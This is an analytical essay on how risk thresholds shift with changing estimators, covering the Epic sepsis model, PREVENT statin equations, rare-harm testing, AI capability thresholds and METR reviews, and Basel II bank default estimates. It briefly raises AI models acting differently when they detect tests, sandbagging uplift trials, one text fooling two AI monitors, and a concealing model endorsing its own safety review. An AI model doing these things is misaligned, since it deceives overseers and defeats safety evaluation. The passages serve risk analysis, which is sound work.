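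The results behind these averages varied widely, and for each model at least 93% of the variation reflected real differences between the tests rather than chance. In one group of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. This may be because sepsis is harder to pick out among very sick people.

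Patel and colleagues also show that the same cut-off can correspond to very different risks. At a score of 45 on the index that predicts deaths, 38% of flagged patients died within the year in a study of people with metastatic cancer, compared with 22% in a study of older adults in general. In their second example, alerts at a sepsis score of 6 were correct 12% of the time in one study and 8% in another, which they present as a difference between sites. But both studies took place at the University of Michigan, and the results probably differed because the studies covered different patients and defined sepsis differently.

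TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes Epic's reply that most of the tests covered first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. The later studies confirm that this is a fair point about ranking, but it is a weaker answer on calibration. Most of the 22 studies did not report calibration, so for most of these models nobody outside Epic can say what actual risk a given cut-off corresponds to.

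### When the patients change

An effective threshold can drift even if it was right when the hospital chose it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked the first sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived, with a fixed cut-off of 6. The share of patients who set off an alert on a typical day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital switched the alerts off.

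The extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. In that case the effective threshold stayed the same and more patients were above it. Alternatively, the model may have misclassified COVID-19 as sepsis, so that a score of 6 meant a lower risk of sepsis than before. The study did not check the alerts against outcomes, so its results don't show which explanation is right. Hospitals would need more staff in the first case and a different cut-off or model in the second.

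Drift can also happen without any rise in alerts. Suppose a new infection doubles the odds of sepsis at every score, while the scores from a hospital's model stay the same. The number of alerts would not change, and a limit set at 6% would then correspond to an actual risk of about 11%. Dutta and colleagues looked for drift over nearly six months in 2024 and found none, but their weekly measures were of how well the model ranked patients, which a uniform doubling of the odds would not change.

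### Replacing the equation for heart risk

When an organization replaces its estimator, the effective threshold can move immediately, as recently happened for tens of millions of Americans. US guidelines recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, partly on the basis of a person's estimated chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. For more than a decade, doctors estimated this risk with the pooled cohort equations, published in 2013, and the guidelines recommended a statin when the estimate reached 7.5%.

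*Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) reports that those equations were overestimating risk by 40% to 80% by the time of the change. If so, the 7.5% limit corresponded to an actual risk of between 4.2% and 5.4%, and doctors were treating people at lower risk than the guideline described.

In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT, based on data from more than 3 million people. It drops race as an input, adds kidney function, and covers ages 30 to 79 instead of 40 to 79. It also gives much lower risk estimates. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) applied both sets of equations to 24,199 people in a national health survey. The median ten-year risk was 6.0% with the old equations and 2.5%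 with PREVENT.

With the threshold left at 7.5%, switching to PREVENT would have removed the statin recommendation for an estimated 10.4 million adults. Earlier studies of the same switch estimated 14 to 17 million. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* found an even steeper drop in ordinary practice, with PREVENT cutting the number eligible by 78% among 36,430 patients at Vanderbilt's primary care clinics who were not taking statins. Eligibility fell because the risk estimates changed, although the patients were no healthier and no committee had decided to accept more heart attacks.

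### How the guidelines responded

The guideline committees anticipated this, because anyone could run both sets of equations on the same survey data, and they changed the limit along with the estimator. As Khan and Eaton summarize it in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the March 2026 guideline recommends a statin at a PREVENT risk of 5% or more and calls one reasonable between 3% and 5%, after a discussion with a clinician. It also newly calls a statin reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%.

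Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026*, a pocket edition of the guideline, gives three reasons for the new limits. PREVENT's estimates are 40% to 50% lower than those from the old equations. A 3% limit on PREVENT covers about as many adults as a 5% limit did before. In trials of people without heart disease, the benefits of statins outweighed the harms once ten-year risk reached 3%.

The second reason, matching the number of patients, preserves the old effective threshold whether or not anyone would have chosen it. The third supports 3% directly, based on the balance of benefit and harm in the trials. Both lead to the same figure here, but if the trials had pointed to 6%, the committee would have had to choose between keeping its existing practice and following its own reasoning.

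The match is looser at the upper limit. An estimate 40% to 50% below 7.5% is between 3.8% and 4.5%, so a limit of 5% is slightly stricter than the old one. Consistent with this, Diao and colleagues estimate that lowering the limit from 7.5% to 5% restored the recommendation for 7.4 million of the 10.4 million people who had lost it, leaving a net loss of 3.0 million.

On the wider criteria, which include everyone for whom a statin is considered reasonable, the number of eligible adults rose by 20.8 million, to 107 million. The 30-year route accounts for most of this increase, because most people aged 40 to 59 have a 30-year risk of at least 10%. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a similar result for people without heart disease who are not yet on treatment, 41% of whom now qualify for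 consideration, up from 26%. Most of the expansion therefore came from a deliberate decision to count harm over a longer period, and little of it from correcting the old estimates.

A blood pressure guideline had gone through the same change a year earlier. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025) sets the limit for starting drugs in mild hypertension at a PREVENT risk of 7.5%. This limit is not comparable to the old statin limit, also 7.5%, because it covers heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes. Spitz and colleagues report from their earlier work that in this case the effects of the new limit and the new equations roughly canceled out, so the number of people eligible for treatment hardly changed.

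### Errors that cancel out

An estimator can be calibrated for a population as a whole and still be wrong for every group in it. Suppose it estimates a 5% risk for each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 80 of the men and 20 of the women come to harm. The estimate is correct overall, since 100 of 2,000 people were harmed, but the actual risk at a 5% limit is 8% for the men and 2% for the women. Whoever set the limit is unintentionally tolerating four times as much risk for men as for women.

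The old heart equations overestimated risk more in men than in women, so a 7.5% limit corresponded to a lower true risk in men than in women. When the 2026 guideline replaced the equations, the number of men receiving or recommended a statin under the stricter criteria fell by 3.5 million, while the number of women rose by 0.6 million. Diao and colleagues suggest that the correction at least partly explains this difference.

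The effect on Black adults is harder to interpret. The share receiving or recommended a statin fell by about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for white adults, probably because the old equations raised the risk estimate for Black patients and PREVENT does not. If the old increase was too large, the limit was stricter for Black patients than for others, and the change corrects this. If it reflected a real difference in risk, whatever its social causes, the change makes the limit laxer for them. According to the pocket guideline, PREVENT is more accurate in every demographic group, which favors the first interpretation. But Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than white Americans and are less likely to get the statins that guidelines already recommend. Diao and colleagues warn that this treatment gap may widen.

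Some groups are different enough that a guideline can sensibly make a recommendation without using the estimator. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* compared the two sets of equations in people with HIV. PREVENT gave a lower risk for 97% of patients, by more than 6 percentage points on average. For most of them, the choice of equation matters less than it seems, because the guideline recommends statins for people with HIV aged 40 and over, whatever their score.

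The sepsis model was similarly uneven across age groups. At the cut-off of 25 in the Boston hospitals, 23% of flagged patients under 34 had sepsis, compared with 14% of those over 69, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. Young patients evidently had to be at higher risk to trigger an alert, and the model missed almost two-thirds of those with sepsis. The figures for young patients are based on only about 19 correct alerts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Results differed much less by race.

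The usual checks can easily miss errors in the risk estimates for one group. In the four-system study of the sepsis model, the fairness audit compared AUCs between groups and found no major problem beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain. But a model that halved every woman's risk estimate and left men's estimates unchanged would pass the same audit, because the AUC within each group would stay the same.

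### Which risk is the true one

All these calculations assume somebody can observe the true risk. For heart disease, the risk observed over ten years depends on what treatment people receive during that time. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) compared both sets of equations with what happened to a large group of US patients. Overall, the older PCE equations overestimated risk, as other studies had found. Among patients who took no statins, however, their estimates were close to the observed risk except in the highest tenth, and PREVENT's estimates were too low.

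The likely reason is that statins prevent heart attacks. When many people in a population start taking them, the number of heart attacks falls, and an equation that matches the observed total will understate the risk of someone who stays untreated. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the untreated risk, because that is what the drug would reduce.

This could change how we interpret the 2026 guideline's move from a 7.5% limit to a 5% limit. If PREVENT gives the right risk, the old limit corresponded to an actual risk of around 4%, and the new one is close to what doctors were already doing. If the old equations give the right risk for untreated people, the old limit did correspond to a risk of roughly 7.5%, and a PREVENT estimate of 5% corresponds to an untreated risk of about 8% to 10%. In that case, the committee raised its limit while appearing to lower it. The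 comparison can't fully settle which estimate is right, since people who go years without a statin differ from those who start one and may well have been healthier to begin with.

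## Harms too rare to check against outcomes

Sepsis and heart attacks are common enough to count, which is how researchers found out that the sepsis and heart-risk thresholds had moved. When the limit is one in 10,000, or one in a billion, there may be no cases to count, and a wrong estimate can go unnoticed for years. An overconfident estimator also distorts these limits the most.

### How many trials a low limit needs

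Suppose trials are independent and each has the same risk of harm, p. The chance of no harm in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is below p, testers need enough harm-free trials for that chance to fall to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this takes about 3/p trials. Testers therefore need about 300 harm-free trials for a limit of 1% and about 30,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. If one trial ends in harm, they need about 47,000 trials in total for the 1 in 10,000 limit.

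In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to Koessler and colleagues. Showing by testing that an aircraft meets this limit would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft carrying passengers, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century.

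Shorter tests offer little reassurance about the long run. Suppose someone starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing. For them, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing is one-half, and the chance that it will last another million hours is about one in a thousand.

Testers can put a phone agent through 30,000 simulated actions far more cheaply than they can fly an aircraft for 30,000 hours. But the 3/p rule only works if the trials resemble real use, and an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Nobody can run trials of the worst harms, such as a pandemic.

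The rule applies to the estimator as well as to the system it judges. Confirming that cases rated at 0.01% risk are that safe would require about 30,000 of them, with known outcomes and no harm in any.

### Multiplying small numbers

When a risk limit is too low to check by testing the whole system, engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, and harm occurs only if both fail. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. Confirming that figure directly would take 3 million trials without harm, but testing the safeguards separately takes only about 3,000 trials each.

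The chance that two safeguards both fail is the product of their separate chances of failure only if they fail independently. In general, it is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has already failed.

| Chance that the second safeguard fails when the first has failed | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
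| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in all four rows, since each still fails once in 1,000 times. The rows differ because of shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or, for two AI monitors, a piece of text that fools both. Engineers have to find those causes by thinking about the system, and they may miss some.

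When a calculated risk is very small, the chance that the model is wrong can easily matter more than the figure itself. Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it relies on a false assumption and the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, and lowering the calculated figure to one in a trillion would barely change that.

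### Limits that no record can confirm

Regulators set very low limits anyway. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Industries that use two such limits generally require operators to keep reducing any risk between them until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By the 3/p rule, confirming the looser limit would take 30,000 plant-years without a death, and confirming the stricter one would take 3 million.

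Regulators' limits on the risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. The strictest limit amounts to one such accident, on average, in about seven times the age of the universe. No one can tell from experience which regulator is right, or even whether a given site complies. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

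Some calculations depend less on guesses about independence. The US used to limit the risk from a rocket launch separately for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, at 30 in a million each. It replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old limits' sum of 90. Adding risks is safer than multiplying them, because the chance that at least one of several accidents happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, however closely the accidents are linked.

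US nuclear regulators also use their safety goals indirectly. The goals help them judge whether power plants in general need a new safety requirement, and inspectors can then check whether plants meet it.

### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar approach for advanced AI in 2024. They considered risk thresholds better in principle but concluded that companies could not yet rely on them for decisions, mainly because the risk estimates were too unreliable. Few incidents had occurred, so estimates had to come from models and expert judgment, and nobody understood well why AI systems fail. Companies knew what their AI systems could do, but governments had the intelligence on who might misuse them and how vulnerable society was.

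They therefore advised companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, and then mostly test for those capabilities. It is much easier for a developer to measure whether a model can break into a computer network than to measure the annual harm from break-ins. But the choice of capability threshold still depends on a risk estimate, and if that estimate is too low, the threshold will let through models that are too dangerous.

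Koessler and colleagues also warned that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to split a risk into stages and have separate assessors estimate each, so that no single person can control the overall estimate. But multiplying the assessors' answers may well give a figure that is too low unless each assessor assumes that all the earlier stages have succeeded, because otherwise the calculation treats the stages as independent.

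### Pricing cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to estimate the harm directly. They divided cyberattacks into pathways by type of attack and attacker skill. For each pathway, the expected annual harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. AI's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it. If a model raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,200 and the success rate from 5% to 10%, and each success caused $2 million in losses, the model would add $140 million in expected harm a year.

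The total also depends on who can use the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, and restricting access to vetted customers lowers the figure. Letting anyone download the model can raise it above 1, because people can then remove the safeguards.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. In the calculation, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, adds $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law, as a reference point for unacceptable harm. To keep the added harm below that, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

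These numbers are much less reliable than they look, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose most of the inputs themselves and fitted the figures for individual pathways to add up to $500 billion. The 90% confidence interval for that total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also left out defensive uses of AI, which might prevent many of the simple scams that make up 73% of the added harm.

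The main conclusion holds despite both problems. Even with the lowest starting figure and no added harm from low-skilled attackers, public access would add about $3.7 billion a year. The conclusion about vetted access, however, changes with the inputs.

A mismatch of units is harder to fix. The legal figure of $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, but the model adds up the damage from a year of mostly small crimes. A yearly total above $1 billion is therefore weak evidence about the chance of one catastrophic attack.

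### What ten trials can show

Perhaps for these reasons, Anterola and colleagues don't base their proposed threshold on the dollar estimate. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network even once within a fixed computing budget. The budget matters because models do better with more computing, and the tests have not reached a level where the improvement stops.

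The published tests used 10 or 15 attempts per model. For each result, the table adds a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, calculated with the standard exact method.

| Model | Complete attacks | True success rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

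Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of both Opus models as below 5%. The trials don't establish this, though it may be true, because showing a rate below 5% with 95% confidence would take about 60 failed attempts in a row.

Their rule for crossing the threshold has a related weakness. They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky attempt can't decide the result. But with this method, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once (for one success in 10 attempts, it is about 0.3%). A single success is therefore enough to cross the threshold, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all 10 attempts and staying below it.

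Even a crude capability threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability under its policy and added safeguards, including a program for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so the result triggered nothing under it.

### Why biological risk gets no number

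Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but don't produce an estimate. Estimates for cyberattacks can draw on breach reports, catalogs of software flaws and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero. Nobody has observed a full attack of this kind succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still give their best guesses, but no existing data could prove them wrong.

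The model's structure is still informative. It has six stages, from planning to evading detection, and an attacker must get through all of them. If one stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however much AI helps with the others. So far, language models have helped most with planning and information, while physical obstacles and hands-on laboratory skill still hold attackers back. This is the main argument that current language models add little risk.

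Multiplying the estimated chances of each stage can understate the risk. When a stage can be completed by several routes, the attacker needs only one of them, so three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of 27%. Groups that are skilled at one stage also tend to be skilled at the next. Suppose nine in ten groups have a 10% chance at each of four stages, and the remaining group has a 90% chance at each. The average chance per stage is 18%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 0.1%. The actual share of groups that succeed is about 6.6%, because nearly all the successes come from the skilled groups. Anterola and colleagues try to avoid this error by estimating each stage separately for each type of attacker, assuming the earlier stages succeeded. They say it is unresolved whether experts can make such estimates.

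The obstacles may not last either, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are starting to replace some of the skills that attackers lack. The argument therefore needs to be rechecked regularly.

Anthropic has run trials of how much its models help people with the relevant tasks, and it treated a doubling of people's scores as a warning sign. Scores rose by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, which was just below the limit. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the near miss and the later decline may both be meaningless. A model that recognized the trial might also have deliberately given less help than it could.

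A doubling is an odd limit for a risk because its size depends on the baseline. Doubling a one-in-a-billion risk adds almost nothing, while doubling a 1% risk adds a great deal, and without a baseline nobody can tell which case a twofold effect is closer to. Koessler and colleagues argue that people should express added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

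Anterola and colleagues would like a threshold that would be crossed when the estimated chance of a successful attack rose by an agreed factor, such as two, in the more pessimistic simulations, provided the increase came from the stages that now hold attackers back. The expert estimates needed to apply this threshold do not exist yet.

### Experts, real and simulated

One way to get such estimates is to ask more experts, combining panels of human specialists with language models that play the part of specialists. Anterola and colleagues follow this method, which comes from Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research group. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the ranges that the specialists and models give, to show how uncertain the total is.

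Barrett and colleagues (2025) provide the closest example, a set of cyberattack scenarios with estimates for each stage. Human experts had checked the estimates of AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios that Anterola and colleagues reviewed, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business.

An analyst can easily and cheaply consult hundreds of simulated experts, but answers from one language model are not independent opinions. If the model has a blind spot, all the answers will probably share it, and averaging them will make the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate. Anterola and colleagues worry similarly about their own assumptions and want human specialists and models from several companies to examine them.

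Estimates made for one scenario are also unreliable in another. Anterola and colleagues applied their stage-by-stage figures for the ransomware attack to the takeover of a company network, where different stages are difficult. Multiplying the figures gave a success rate of about 8%. Varying only the two hardest stages within a plausible range gave rates from 5% to 12%. In the simulated network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 60% of its attempts. The 8% and 60% figures measure different things, since the simulation gives every model a fixed way in, but the gap shows how much an estimate can depend on the method. Anterola and colleagues left the 8% figure out of their dollar total.

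### Risk in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its main claims express risk in words. The report describes severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

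Readers can turn these words into very different numbers. Someone who takes them to mean 1% and 70% gets a risk of 0.3%, while someone who takes them to mean 5% and 55% gets about 2.3%. If a public body had set a limit of 1%, the two readers would disagree about whether Anthropic met it.

Four arguments support the first claim, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behavior. Alone, each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. Four independent arguments that each cut the odds to a third of their previous value would cut them to 1/81 of the original. If a single hidden flaw would defeat all four, together they support the claim little more than one would. Anthropic lists two possible flaws of this kind among its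 limitations: models might be better at concealment or at noticing tests than it believes.

The report also contains a review of the argument, written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The review could catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it adds less evidence about concealment, because a model that was hiding its aims would have a reason to approve the argument.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, provided an external review of Anthropic's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither.

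### A threshold on the speed of progress

Developers have mostly given up on estimating the harm that could follow if AI systems speed up AI research and new models arrive faster than people can prepare for them. They have no precedent for calculating the damage, so Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on speed instead. It would apply when a model causes AI to progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for three months or more.

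Anthropic set a lower threshold for itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that under the policy that took effect in July 2026, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. Speed can be measured, at least in principle, so this threshold should be easier to check than one for catastrophic harm.

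In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. In the first outside review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR was persuaded largely by other evidence that emerged later, including its own tests. The review came out in May, a month after Mythos Preview, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the review nor Anthropic's report applied to that more capable model.

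In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In the private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

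The public wording therefore understated what Anthropic's own figures suggested. It was accurate about which side of the limit the central estimate fell on, but it left out how close to the limit the estimate was and how uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

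METR's own measurement shows that a limit of two is hard to apply. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Brinsa reports that METR's main statistical analysis gave 1.9, and that changing one assumption about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

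Outsiders can do little to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers largely have to trust METR's conclusions, though METR was free to publish the main ones and to point out where redactions mattered.

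Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not have to settle the dispute over whether the measured speed-up was slightly above or below two.

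## When the owner of the model gains from low estimates: banking and credit

Unlike a hospital using a sepsis score, a bank often gains a good deal from a low estimate of its own risk, because regulators let large banks estimate the risks that determine how much capital they must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A bank that needs less of it can put the difference into profitable investments. Loans default often enough for economists to compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults.

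### The regulator's formula and the bank's estimate

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, designed the main system of this kind. Its Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own "internal ratings" once its supervisor has approved the model behind them. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD) within a year, and a formula set by the Committee converts the PD into a capital requirement.

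The Basel Committee, which wrote the rules, also chose the threshold, a limit on how often a bank may fail. According to its *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), losses should exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years on average, a confidence level of 99.9%. The Committee chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates.

The formula for a loan to a company can be written in two lines:

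K = LGD × (D − PD) × A

D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

K is the capital required, as a share of the loan. LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. D is the share of similar borrowers who would default in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. The formula subtracts PD because the bank has to cover the losses of an average year separately, for instance by setting aside provisions. A raises the capital requirement for longer loans and equals 1 for a one-year loan.

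The second line assumes that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls too low, and that this value depends on both the economy and the company's own luck. N, the normal distribution, converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, and G does the reverse. R measures how closely companies' fortunes follow the economy. The Committee set it at 24% for the safest large companies, falling to 12% for the riskiest.

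The table shows the capital the bank needs for a €1 million loan to a large company if it reports a PD of 2% and if it reports 1%. The loan runs for two and a half years and has an LGD of 40%.

| | PD of 2% | PD of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the one-in-a-thousand year (D) | 19.0% | 14.0% |
| Maturity adjustment (A) | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Capital required | €81,700 | €65,600 |
| Expected loss, covered separately | €8,000 | €4,000 |

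The capital figures match the risk weights in *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022), published by the Saudi central bank (SAMA). Halving the estimate reduces the capital the bank needs by about a fifth. On €10 billion of such loans, that frees about €160 million, enough to support another €2.4 billion of lending at the lower estimate.

If the true PD is 2%, the lower estimate also changes the regulator's threshold in practice. Suppose a bank holds only one-year loans of this kind and reports a PD of 1% for all of them. By the Committee's formula, losses would then exceed the bank's capital and provisions about once in 240 years instead of once in 1,000 years. The formula still uses 99.9%, but the effective confidence level has fallen to about 99.6%.

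The curve that links PD to capital is steepest for the safest borrowers. Lowering an estimate from 0.10% to 0.05% takes off only a twentieth of a percentage point but cuts the capital requirement by 34%. (Current Basel rules, which the BIS, an international bank owned by central banks, publishes, don't accept an estimate below 0.05% for a company.)

### German banks before and after approval

Germany's switch to Basel II was an unusually good test of whether banks lower their risk estimates when they gain from doing so. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, the 45 that chose the internal ratings approach made about half the loans.

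Those 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once. Each agreed a timetable with the supervisor, which examined the models one portfolio at a time. So for several years the same bank had some loans whose PDs determined its capital and others whose PDs did not yet affect it, and it reported PDs for both. The table shows averages for 2008 to 2012.

| | PD determines capital | PD does not yet count |
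|---|---|---|
| Average PD reported | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In the portfolios where PDs determined capital, banks reported less risk and had more defaults. They underestimated defaults in all five years, which included both a recession and a recovery. Interest rates were also higher on these loans, which suggests that the banks knew the loans were risky. The evidence on interest rates is thinner, because the register doesn't record them and Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayment patterns and company accounts for a small part of the sample.

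Averages like these could differ because the portfolios contained different companies. So Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement and the other's did not. Both banks were estimating the same event, since German loan contracts generally treat a default on one loan as a default on all. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it affected the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, with a PD of 0.38%, correcting an underestimate of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

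The gap between estimated and actual defaults was widest where a low estimate benefited the banks most. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the new rules into four equal groups by reported PD. In the lowest group, banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, but 0.53% of borrowers defaulted, almost nine times the estimate. In the next three groups, actual defaults were 4.5, 2.7 and 1.2 times the estimate. Replacing the reported PDs with actual default rates would have required the banks to find another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they held against the unsecured part of these loans. The lowest group accounted for €24.4 billion of that.

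Some of this pattern would appear even if the banks had been honest. Sorting loans by an estimate with random errors tends to put loans whose risk was underestimated in the lowest group and loans whose risk was overestimated in the highest. But in the German data, the estimates for the highest group were too low as well, so random error can't explain the whole pattern.

If 0.53% were the long-run default rate for the lowest group, a bank that held only one-year loans of this kind would exhaust its capital about once in 23 years. The true long-run rate may be lower, because the data cover a recession, but the Committee's margin for estimation error still looks far too small to cover a ninefold mistake.

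### How the estimates came to be low

Behn and colleagues tested for the simplest form of cheating, in which a bank waits for approval and then marks down the PDs of its existing loans. They found no significant change in PDs when a loan moved to the new rules. But by 2010, the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than the estimates for loans made in the year before it.

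They think the change in incentives made the models worse, even though nobody had altered the equations. An estimate of the probability of default depends partly on judgments, such as how good a company's managers are. Before the reform, a loan officer who had doubts about a company had good reason to record them. Afterwards, recording them increased the capital the bank had to hold. The supervisor could check the equation but had no practical way to know what the officer had left out.

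Banks with less capital to spare had more to gain, and they reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) than better-capitalized banks did for the same company in the same year. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also reported lower PDs. Among the best-capitalized quarter of banks, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed. If the error came only from failing to predict the recession, it's hard to see why its size would depend on how badly the bank needed capital.

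Behn and colleagues describe the banks as having "optimized" the rules and don't accuse them of fraud. The reform also shifted business toward the banks that used it, which increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with fixed capital charges. The increase was largest for companies with low reported PDs, where the estimates were furthest off.

### Honest reasons for a low estimate

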